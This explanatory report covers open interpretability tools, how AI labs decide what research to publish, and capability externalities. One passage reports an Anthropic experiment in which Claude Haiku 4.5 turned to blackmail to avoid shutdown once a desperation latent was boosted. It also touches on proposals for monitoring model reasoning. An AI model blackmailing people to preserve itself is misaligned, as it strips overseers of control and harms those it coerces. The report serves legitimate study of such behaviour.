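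He and colleagues promised to release the code and weights for the last entry "in the coming months". Neither was in Neuronpedia's catalogue in November 2026, though the team could have published them elsewhere.

A dictionary that researchers can download is a safer basis for later research than a hosted service, because nobody can take back copies that others already have. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a website where people could turn features up and down while they chatted with the model, but Goodfire had retired the website and its programming interface by February 2026. Neuronpedia's catalogue also includes an SAE that Goodfire supplied for Llama 3.3 70B.

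Several groups did not release the text they used to train their SAEs. Google DeepMind and Alibaba used in-house text similar to the language models' own training data. Outsiders can inspect the finished dictionary but can't retrain it under the same conditions. They also can't tell whether a concept lacks a latent because it was rare in the text or because of a fault such as absorption. Partly for this reason, He et al. chose FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The Llama Scope team also used a public collection.

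Many dictionaries also describe a base model, which has only learned to continue text, while most people use the chat version. In *Qwen-Scope*, the SAEs for six of the seven models come from base versions. Alibaba writes in its instructions that using them on the chat versions is also reasonable in most situations. But Smith and colleagues found that further training on chat data made their Gemma Scope SAEs better at detecting harmful intent, so the difference between base and chat versions can matter. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained the base model's SAEs further on conversations to produce a second version for each chat model.

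A CC-BY-4.0 licence allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the source. It covers only the dictionaries, and Google publishes the Gemma 2 models under separate terms. Qwen's licence restricts use.

### Loading a dictionary and looking up a latent

Researchers can use the SAELens library to download and run existing SAEs or train their own. The download page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* includes an example that loads an SAE in a few lines of code, in which the user names the release and the SAE. In April 2026, Neuronpedia announced that SAELens now included SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with 16,000 artificial features. Because the correct features are known, researchers can use it to test new training methods.

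Neuronpedia also built on work that others had shared. Anthropic published "dashboards" for its early SAEs, pages that show the texts on which each latent fires. Callum McDougall then wrote SAE Vis, a free program that reproduces these dashboards. Neuronpedia used SAE Vis to display other people's SAEs, as *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes. McDougall later led the work on Gemma Scope 2.

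By November 2026, Neuronpedia let users search more than 50 million latents and other directions. Its founder, Johnny Lin, is a former Apple engineer, and its funders include Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. A typical page shows the texts that activate a latent most, the output tokens it promotes, how often it fires, and a label written by a language model. For many SAEs, visitors can also enter their own text to see whether the latent fires, which is a quick way to test a label on text that almost fits it. The site's *Qwen-Scope* pages don't offer this feature, so anyone who wants to test those latents has to download the SAE.

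Neuronpedia released its code and four terabytes of data in March 2025, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Research groups can therefore analyse millions of labels and examples at once, or run their own copy of the site.

### How a flaw in Gemma Scope led to a new training method

The discovery of absorption shows how this can work over several rounds. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope in the summer of 2024. Within months, Chanin and colleagues, who had no part in training it, noticed that a latent for words starting with S failed to fire on "short". They traced the cause and found the same fault in hundreds of public SAEs. They could do this because they could download the dictionaries. Dashboards would have shown them the texts on which the latent fired, but they needed to know where it did not fire and what happened when they removed the latent that had taken its place.

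Bussmann and colleagues then developed Matryoshka SAEs, partly to reduce absorption, and the design did well at separating concepts in SAEBench. In December 2025 Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with the Matryoshka method, which it said resolved "certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". It didn't name the flaws, but absorption is probably among them.

The whole cycle took less than a year and a half. The work moved between Google DeepMind and outside researchers, and Neel Nanda, who had worked on Gemma Scope, co-authored the Matryoshka paper. McDougall and colleagues, who made the new suite, ask outside researchers to find out whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting and how much the dictionaries still miss.

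### Repeating Anthropic's circuit work on open models

When Anthropic published its method for attribution graphs in early 2025, there was no public code to run it. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme then wrote a library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). The user only has to name an open model and a set of transcoders, and the library computes and displays the graph for any prompt. The user can then change a feature to test the explanation. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library leaves their decoders on disk until it needs them. It works for models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open code. EleutherAI independently published a second implementation.

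Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, then compared their results. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced their joint report that August. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that when they gave Gemma 2 2B the text "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas became active first and then features for saying "Austin", much as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. For this model, circuit-tracer can use transcoders that Google DeepMind had released a year earlier in Gemma Scope.

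Other findings were new. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how Llama 3.2 1B handles the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". The fragment can continue with "he was arrested", where the file is what the suspect changed, or with "was discarded", where the file is the subject of a new clause. They found features that track where clauses end, and changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

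Research on the open models also revealed weaknesses in the method. Earlier research had found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate features for particular combinations of numbers, like the entries of a lookup table. The transcoder may give the right answer for each prompt while hiding the general rule, much as SAEs break up a circle of weekdays. In many other graphs, so much of the influence came from the transcoder's errors that the researchers couldn't trace the important steps.

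Lindsey and colleagues add that the behaviours they found in small models were often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That makes a failed replication in a small model hard to interpret. If a graph for Gemma 2 2B shows no planning, the method might have missed planning that did occur, or the model might be too weak to plan.

### What outsiders can't check

These replications show that Anthropic's method gives sensible results on models Anthropic didn't build, but they don't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude. To check whether a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet stands for errors in code, an outsider would need the SAE and a way to record Claude's activations, and Anthropic has published neither. Readers can judge whether the published examples fit the label, but they can't try new text, look for latents the researchers overlooked, or count how often the method failed.

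OpenAI's persona research has the same limit. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models, which makes the general account more credible. But OpenAI's experiments are still the only evidence that latent number 10 drives GPT-4o's misbehaviour.

Anthropic's researchers can repeat each other's work, and sometimes do. In 2025 they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the next line. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the same couplet with a natural language autoencoder, and its description of the model's activation also mentioned the rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the edit moved the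 model off its planned rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence because the result was the same with a different tool and a different model, although both studies came from the same company.

Anyone can now use natural language autoencoders on open models. In May 2026, Neuronpedia made available two that Anthropic had trained, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each user could request descriptions for up to 1,920 tokens an hour without running the models. Training the Gemma autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the first stage of training on summaries. Within weeks of the release, a blogger at iter.ca was using the published weights to test whether a model could write equally good descriptions from the input text alone, without seeing the activation. This is a serious challenge to the method, because descriptions that anyone could guess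 from the text would reveal little about the model.

Outsiders can't run that test on the descriptions that mattered most in Anthropic's safety work. The public never had access, even as a chatbot, to the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian.

### Shared dictionaries and shared errors

If many groups use the same dictionary, its faults can appear in all their results. Five papers that find the same latent in Gemma Scope all rely on one training run, so they are not five independent confirmations. Comparing two Gemma Scope SAEs is only a partial check, because they share a seed. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues included extra SAEs with other seeds for some layers, though only for one combination of width and sparsity in each set.

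Shared labels carry a similar risk. Most people who look up a latent on Neuronpedia see a description that a language model wrote, and few will check it. Lin and Chanin point out that these descriptions depend on many subjective choices, such as the prompt's wording and the examples the model sees. Such labels contributed to AxBench's poor results for SAEs.

The supply of dictionaries also influences which models people study. Neuronpedia's catalogue listed 43 models in November 2026, counting each size and version separately. Google made 21 of them and Alibaba 12. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists studying a broader range of models as an open problem. A finding that holds for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen might not hold for a model with a different design or training data, and the most capable models are closed.

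Dictionaries also go out of date, because each new model needs its own. Google has since published Gemma 4, and the SAEs for it on Neuronpedia come from Chanin rather than Google DeepMind. Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the model. In November 2026 Neuronpedia added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations contributed by the community.

Keeping dictionaries private would probably make the errors worse. If every group trained its own SAE without sharing it, the SAEs' faults would still overlap, because absorption results from the training objective rather than from one unlucky run. The faults would also be harder to find, because outsiders couldn't test for them.

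A shared dictionary is most useful for comparing methods, because differences in the results can't come from differences in the dictionary. A claim about the language model needs more evidence, and a good test is whether it also holds with a second dictionary from another group. Researchers can already run this test on Llama 3.1 8B without training anything new, because Fudan University and EleutherAI have both released SAEs for it. The test can't rule out faults that both dictionaries share, but it would catch a latent that exists only because of one group's random seed or choice of training text.

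## Why laboratories publish this research, and what each holds back

The Gemma Scope dictionaries were expensive to train, but Google DeepMind put them online for anyone to use, including competitors. Companies that give away work like this usually say they do it for everyone's safety, but they also benefit from it, and some say so openly.

### Helping competitors build safer models

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu gave a public-interest case for sharing alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend. They wrote that OpenAI would share it "when it's safe to do so". They wanted to be open about how well the company's methods worked, and they wanted every developer of human-level AI to use the best methods available. The second aim follows from their view that an AI system with the wrong goals could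 endanger all of humanity. If they are right, a company's own safety methods do little to protect it from an accident at a competitor that lacks them.

This argument depends on other developers using what they read. In notes on a similar essay by Anthropic, the software designer Andy Matuschak asked whether and why other laboratories would pay attention to published safety work. With SAEs, they clearly do. Alibaba's team trained the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries with OpenAI's remedy for dead latents, at the same loss weight, 1/32. But a company can copy a method without using it for safety. Some of the uses Alibaba demonstrates are ordinary product improvements, such as stopping a model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer. There is good evidence that competitors adopt published methods, but much less that this makes their models safer.

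Another public-spirited reason to publish is that outsiders find mistakes. *Hello World*, the first post on the blog OpenAI started for its alignment researchers in late 2025, explains that the company would rather put out promising ideas early and get feedback. The discovery of absorption in Gemma Scope shows how valuable outside scrutiny can be. But Chanin and colleagues had to download the dictionaries to find that fault, and readers of a paper about a closed model can't do that. Catching errors is therefore a stronger reason to release dictionaries than papers, and companies with closed models mostly release papers.

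### Recruits, reputation and free research

Laboratories use their publications to recruit. In their 2022 post, Leike, Schulman and Wu admitted that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability and invited readers with the right background to apply for a job. *Hello World* ends with a hiring notice too. Companies also have to let researchers publish something if they want to keep them, because researchers' careers depend on publishing. After Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publication, one researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer". According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the new rules led some people to leave.

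Reputation is harder to document as a motive, because few companies give it as a reason for publishing. It came up in the comments on *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog*, where someone suggested that Google DeepMind start a similar site. A commenter from Google DeepMind replied that its researchers already post informal work on public forums, where readers can find it just as easily. The commenter wrote that a separate site mainly attaches the company's brand to the research, which improves the company's reputation and can bring the research more readers whether or not it is good. The person who made the suggestion was convinced and withdrew it. The commenter works for a competitor of OpenAI, but also knows from experience how a laboratory decides where to post.

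A company can also use its research to influence regulation. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, opposes laws that would make companies run interpretability tests, because nobody yet knows what such a law should require. He supports a lighter rule that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argues that companies could then learn from each other, and that the public could see which of them behave more responsibly. Anthropic would probably look good under this rule, since it already publishes a lot of interpretability research and reports using it in its safety tests.

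The same essay connects interpretability to limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei writes that if democratic countries were one or two years ahead, they could use part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. The limits may be good policy, but they would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

Companies that release dictionaries for their own models also get free research on those models. Alibaba's Qwen Team hopes outsiders will find new mechanisms in Qwen models and new uses for the dictionaries. Alibaba could use any of these findings in its next model. Google DeepMind has already benefited in this way, since it trained Gemma Scope 2 with a method that outside researchers had helped develop. A company whose main models are closed gets less. It can use outsiders' improvements to the method, but it gets no free research on its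 own products. This may partly explain why Google and Alibaba release such large sets of dictionaries and Anthropic and OpenAI don't.

Amodei's essay combines most of these motives. He urges the whole scientific community to work on interpretability and advertises jobs at Anthropic. He also says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need an explanation for each decision, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires one. He adds that competitors who don't want this to happen should invest more in interpretability themselves.

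For most interpretability papers, all these motives favour publication, so we can't tell from a paper which of them mattered. We learn more from cases where publishing would hurt the company, such as when the results are embarrassing or a competitor could use the data.

### Why interpretability is easier to release than training methods

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names training data, computing power and better algorithms as the three main ingredients of better models. A competitor who read "Scaling Monosemanticity" would learn a lot about training a large SAE, and that Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but very little about the text, computing power or algorithms Anthropic used to train the model. SAE research starts when the model is finished, so researchers can describe their work in detail without explaining how the company made the model.

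A list by Conjecture, a company founded to work on alignment, makes the difference concrete. In its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), Conjecture gives five examples of information that its staff should presume dangerous:

1. code that trains networks faster
2. a new technique for training them faster
3. a new theory that leads to such techniques
4. the fact that Conjecture has used a known technique of this kind
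5. the fact that Conjecture is interested in using one

The last two are on the list because they could alert others to a technique that works. A typical SAE paper contains nothing from this list, although a theory of how networks represent concepts might eventually lead to the third item.

A trained dictionary is also of little direct use to a competitor, because it fits only the model whose activations it describes. But a competitor could train any model on the text used to make the dictionary, which may be why Google DeepMind and Alibaba kept that text private. They may also have had other reasons, such as copyright.

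Companies publish some of their training methods. Anthropic divides its research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic mostly doesn't publish it. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. "Alignment science", which includes interpretability, examines whether models are really aligned and whether those training methods work.

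Laboratories sometimes publish methods with great commercial value, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their work on RLHF. Interpretability research is easier to release because most of it doesn't directly help competitors train better models. That could change if developers start using latents during training, as Alibaba has already tried. In one experiment, it added a penalty on latents for particular languages during fine-tuning to teach the model not to switch languages by mistake.

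### Safety-washing

Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses safety research to look responsible while its main business makes AI more dangerous. They also use the term for ordinary product work that a company presents as safety research.

Matuschak's notes explain why people are suspicious, though they don't use the term. He complains that Anthropic's essay doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees will have strong reasons to speed up AI. He writes that if Anthropic claims it will resist this pressure, it has to explain how. Others accuse Anthropic's leaders of letting early investors and staff believe the company would not push the limits of what AI can do, and then releasing models that did.

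Interpretability can be used to reassure people because its promise is easy to understand. In his 2025 essay, Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan that would show what is wrong with a model. He writes that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and gives 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting most problems in models. A month earlier, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made basic SAE research a lower priority after disappointing results. Amodei also warns that AI may advance too quickly for interpretability to be ready in time, which makes his essay less reassuring.

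Anthropic responds to part of the charge in its essay, arguing that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models because some problems may appear only in those models and some safety methods work only on them. It also argues that RLHF was real safety research, even though it makes money, because later safety techniques build on it. And if safer models are also more valuable, other developers have a reason to invest in safety.

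These are good replies to the claim that profitable work can't be safety research, but they don't answer Matuschak's question about incentives, because a company that cared only about profit could give the same replies.

Publishing results that make a company look bad is better evidence of good faith, because a company that only wanted good publicity would leave them out. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic described an experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude normally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. When the researchers strengthened one latent related to desperation, Claude resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's researchers have also been open about how often attribution graphs and SAEs failed to help them.

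But outsiders can't count the bad results that a company never publishes. Even if every published paper is honest, the company may still be safety-washing, because that charge is partly about whether the research affects what it builds and sells. Judging that would require knowing about decisions that companies mostly make in private, such as whether to delay a release because of a worrying result.

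### What Anthropic publishes

Most large laboratories publish their interpretability methods and findings, and any trained dictionaries they release are for models whose weights are already public. They withhold the dictionaries for their closed models and most of what a competitor would need to train a similar model.

Anthropic has an unusually explicit policy of generally not publishing capabilities research, because it doesn't want AI to advance faster. It also tries to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, even when it doesn't publish how it achieved them. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It says it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

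The interpretability team publishes its main papers on its website, Transformer Circuits. It also posts short updates there, which it asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some describe work that will later become a paper. Others make small points that the team doesn't expect to write a paper about, and that outsiders might otherwise never hear of. The desperation experiment appeared in one of these updates. Readers can see how the team did it, but they can't repeat it, because Anthropic hasn't published the weights of Claude Haiku 4.5 or the latents.

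Amodei keeps the weights closed because he believes a developer loses control of an advanced model as soon as it publishes them. As The Next Web puts it, a company cannot withdraw a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. In July 2026, after many in the industry had signed an open letter supporting open weights, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them, but he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He worried especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

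One critic gave a simpler explanation, writing that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, said it was more interesting to see who hadn't signed the letter than who had. Both explanations may be true. Closed weights protect Anthropic's income and also limit misuse, so the decision to keep them closed doesn't show which reason matters more to the company.

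Anthropic shares its tools by releasing versions that work on other companies' open models, so it doesn't have to open Claude. Other researchers get a working method, and Anthropic keeps its safeguards and its product.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google used to publish even its most valuable AI research, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points. Papers on generative AI that the company considers "strategic" now have to wait six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher said the company would not publish the transformer paper today.

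Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers with ideas that competitors could use and papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Ideas that competitors could use are ordinary trade secrets, but withholding unfavorable results is more troubling for safety, because the public needs to know about a model's weaknesses. According to Sada Elbalad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, one of the blocked papers suggested that Gemini was less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. Another described security flaws in ChatGPT, and managers reportedly feared that it would look like an attack on OpenAI.

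A person close to Google DeepMind disputed part of this, saying that the company doesn't block papers about security flaws but gives the affected developer a chance to fix them first, which is normal practice in computer security. The company acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shares a lot of research with academics. ITdaily traces the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and began to put products first.

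In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, called the restrictions the end of an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine Google DeepMind releasing anything as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, under the new rules.

The prediction has not come true for interpretability so far. Smith and colleagues published their negative results on SAEs only days or weeks before the Financial Times report. In December 2025, eight months after the report, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which was much larger than the first version.

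This fits the account that the former researchers gave. Smith and colleagues' results reflected badly on a research method, but they didn't make Gemini look worse than its competitors. The team had tested the method on Gemma, an open model. Competitors also have no obvious way to use Gemma Scope 2 to build a better chatbot. The rules may still have delayed some interpretability papers, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know when a paper was ready. In the discussion of OpenAI's blog, someone who had worked on a Google DeepMind paper mentioned Google DeepMind's "internal publication restrictions" as an obstacle to informal posts.

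### OpenAI, Alibaba and Goodfire

OpenAI promised in 2022 to share alignment research "when it's safe", but left itself to decide what is safe. It has since published its SAE methods and its findings about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not its SAEs for GPT-4.

Some research stays inside a company because nobody writes it up. The researcher who announced OpenAI's alignment blog had found more safety research at the company than expected after joining the team. Much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main website, and most of the company's researchers didn't use the forums where such work usually appears. The blog is meant for this work, which OpenAI says it would otherwise not have published. Like Anthropic's updates, it makes research easier to share. These formats probably do more for openness than another promise would, at least where the obstacle is time rather than secrecy.

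Alibaba presents its dictionaries mainly as tools for developers. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their activity on the faulty answer and found a very active one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English. They also used latents to find redundant questions in benchmarks, recognise toxic text in several languages, and create examples of endless repetition so that training could discourage it.

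All of this would be useful to a company that cared only about its product, so Alibaba could justify releasing the dictionaries without a safety argument. If developers use them to improve applications built on Qwen, more people will use Qwen. Safety researchers can also use the dictionaries, whatever Alibaba's motives were.

Goodfire differs because interpretability is its product. It has to convince customers that it understands models better than they do, and publishing research is a good way to do that. Its results don't always favour its earlier tools. Its first public product was built on an SAE, but its 2026 study found that single neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. A company that sells its skill in interpretability can publish such a result more easily than one that depends on a particular dictionary.

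Goodfire has also held things back for safety reasons, as when it left features it considered harmful out of its public Llama 3 website.

### Openness as the default

University groups and non-profit organisations usually publish everything they can. Academics need publications for their careers, and most study models that anyone can download, so they have no product or secret training recipe to protect.

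EleutherAI, a non-profit that began as an online community of volunteers, has never required everything to be public, despite its reputation for complete openness. Its members weighed the benefits and risks of each project, and in 2022 its position was that it would not release a language model more capable than any that existed. They also found it hard to keep discoveries quiet in a community that anyone could join.

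### Secrecy as the default

Some safety researchers have concluded that even alignment research is too risky to publish routinely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of alignment, adopted this view in 2018. Its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most of its results would stay internal unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI was trying to make vague ideas such as "optimisation" precise enough to build safe AI on. Although it didn't work on SAEs, part of its research looked for kinds of reasoning that would be transparent from the start.

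One of Soares's reasons was that nobody can predict which ideas will make AI more powerful. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed limits on the error, makes calculations more reliable but not faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, though it contains no instructions for building an image classifier. Soares thought that a successful theory of alignment might turn out like either of them, and that it could take years to find out which. He added that this matters less if powerful AI is close, because there would be little time for anyone to build on the theory.

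Another reason was that some researchers held back from new ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether they were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI also thought that half-finished ideas are of little use to others, and that explaining them takes time away from research.

OpenAI's blog is based on the opposite view of half-finished ideas. Both organisations may be right about their own work. If someone posts a rough idea about SAEs, other researchers can test it on a public model. A rough idea about what "optimisation" means is much harder to test, so MIRI had less to gain from early feedback.

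In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. By 2024, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and public communication over research, and considered candid public communication a good default.

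Soares didn't blame secrecy, and one failed project can't show that secrecy caused the failure. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work throughout. But because the main project stayed private, outsiders couldn't help find out which of the three explanations was right, whereas in SAE research they have often helped answer such questions.

Conjecture's more detailed 2022 policy classified every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while named groups could know about a private one. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as secret, and the default was to agree. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed, though Conjecture was still choosing the outsiders when it published the policy. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their job.

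Conjecture explained the need for small groups with a calculation. If each of n people keeps a secret with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is

chance that the secret holds = pⁿ

If p = 0.95, the chance is about 21% with 30 people and 77% with five. These numbers depend on a guess about p, but the chance falls quickly as the group grows, even when everyone is quite reliable.

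The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of human-level AI, and explicitly excluded information that might merely embarrass the company. At Google DeepMind, researchers reported that managers also held back papers that made Gemini look bad.

Conjecture's policy made secrecy the default for risky projects, but the company still published interpretability research. In December 2022, less than five months later, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues there published an interim report that may have helped start a field of research. Goodfire traces the use of SAEs on language models to this report.

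### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the companies released more interpretability work than before. Alibaba published its first large set of dictionaries, and Anthropic released its natural language autoencoders. OpenAI continued to post informal research on its *Alignment Research Blog*. It also posted an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

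Google made the largest changes, mostly to who controls AI research and who may speak about it. In August, it moved control of its AI work from London to California. Demis Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its former chief technology officer, took charge of developing Gemini. Insider.gr's *Google*, citing the Financial Times, describes the aim as turning a scientific research culture into a business built on AI products. If the former researchers were right that commercial pressure led to the embargo, the reorganization will probably make commercially valuable research harder to publish.

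Google also announced that it would move a 90-person team from Google DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and government relations. The team assesses whether Gemini models could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. Some members worried they would lose independence and contact with the developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access and Google would continue to support publishing research externally, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

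In September, Google opened the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on human-level AI. In one of the first, the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that AI systems don't have to become harder to monitor. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, they suggest limiting how many computation steps a model can take in sequence without leaving a readable record of its reasoning, or requiring developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. In another essay, Hassabis proposes an American-led body to test advanced models before release. Like Amodei in 2025, Google is publishing ideas about transparency alongside proposals for rules it would have to follow.

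In October, a research engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind in London told the BBC that her contract barred her from ever criticising Google. Other British staff then found the same clause in their own contracts, and some feared it could stop them from warning the public about dangers from AI. British law protects certain disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also changed the contracts of new employees so that the restriction ends when they leave, but it hasn't said whether it will change existing contracts.

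## How published interpretability work could speed up or misuse AI

Conjecture and MIRI kept some of their research secret mainly because they feared it would speed up AI. When safety research unintentionally helps make AI more powerful, researchers call the effect a capability externality. Published interpretability work might also help people misuse existing models, or spoil the tools researchers use to check those models.

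### The 2023 debate about publishing

In April 2023, two alignment researchers set out the case for caution on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and collected their colleagues' opinions. They argued that understanding a system makes it easier to improve, just as a better understanding of biology led to better medicine. They admitted that interpretability had hardly ever improved a model, and that most progress in AI had come from broad ideas plus trial and error. But interpretability hadn't done much for safety either. If it becomes more useful for both purposes as it gets better, the lack of harm so far might only mean that it didn't work well yet.

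One researcher thought that reliably detecting deception might take enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand, as ordinary code, without any training. Anyone who understood models that well could probably build much better ones. Neel Nanda agreed that successful interpretability would help both with detecting deception and with building better models. But he thought the field had so far to go that secrecy would do more harm than good, and that newcomers worried about this far too much.

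Nate Soares, whose institute had made secrecy its default in 2018, took a position between these in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that the field wasn't close to any finding that would significantly strengthen AI, and that keeping its work private now would slow its growth. But he expected that if interpretability ever got good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would first lead to serious capability improvements, and he wanted researchers to stop publishing before that happened. He also thought keeping ordinary capabilities research private was much more important. He doesn't explain how researchers would know when to stop, although he had warned that a theory's uses can take years to emerge.

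Both sides noted that far more people work on making AI stronger than on making it safe. Supporters of publishing concluded that an interpretability paper adds a lot to the small field of safety and almost nothing to the huge field of capabilities. Opponents concluded that more people would look for ways to use the paper to make AI stronger, and would succeed sooner because their problem is easier. One reply was that a problem may be easier because it has many solutions, so one more hardly matters, while a single workable idea can matter enormously for a problem with no known solution. These arguments can't settle the question without examples of what happened to real findings.

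### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The most discussed example started in 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer's attention mechanism that search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They argued that this simple operation accounts for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to find out why state-space models were worse at language than transformers. A transformer's attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state-space model carries a running summary from token to token, and its computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

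Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the recall task, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then another "a", and should answer 2. Existing state-space models often failed, so they designed a new layer, H3, to handle these tasks. One part of H3 remembers the last few tokens. It uses this memory to detect that "a" came before the 2, and passes the 2 to a second part, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the layer multiplies the stored value by a signal from the current token, which retrieves the 2.

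The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models on the artificial tasks and the perplexity of 12-layer models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
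| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | does not apply |

H3 is a real case of interpretability contributing to a better design. Without any attention, it closed most of the gap to the transformer. But the version that beat the transformer kept two attention layers, and the older Gated State Spaces design also beat the transformer when given the same two layers, with a perplexity only 0.2 higher than H3's. The win over the transformer therefore owed little to the layer that interpretability had inspired. Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, which again had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

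*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presented H3 to safety researchers as the first real example of a risk they had worried about only in theory. It noted that the paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, also credited interpretability research. One of the two researchers who had started the April debate replied that earlier designs had come with similar claims, but none had improved the best models, and no such gain was known to have lasted as models grew. Almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks ends this way. The reply did not rule out the risk, however. Because so few ideas last, each failure tells us little about the next idea, and a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

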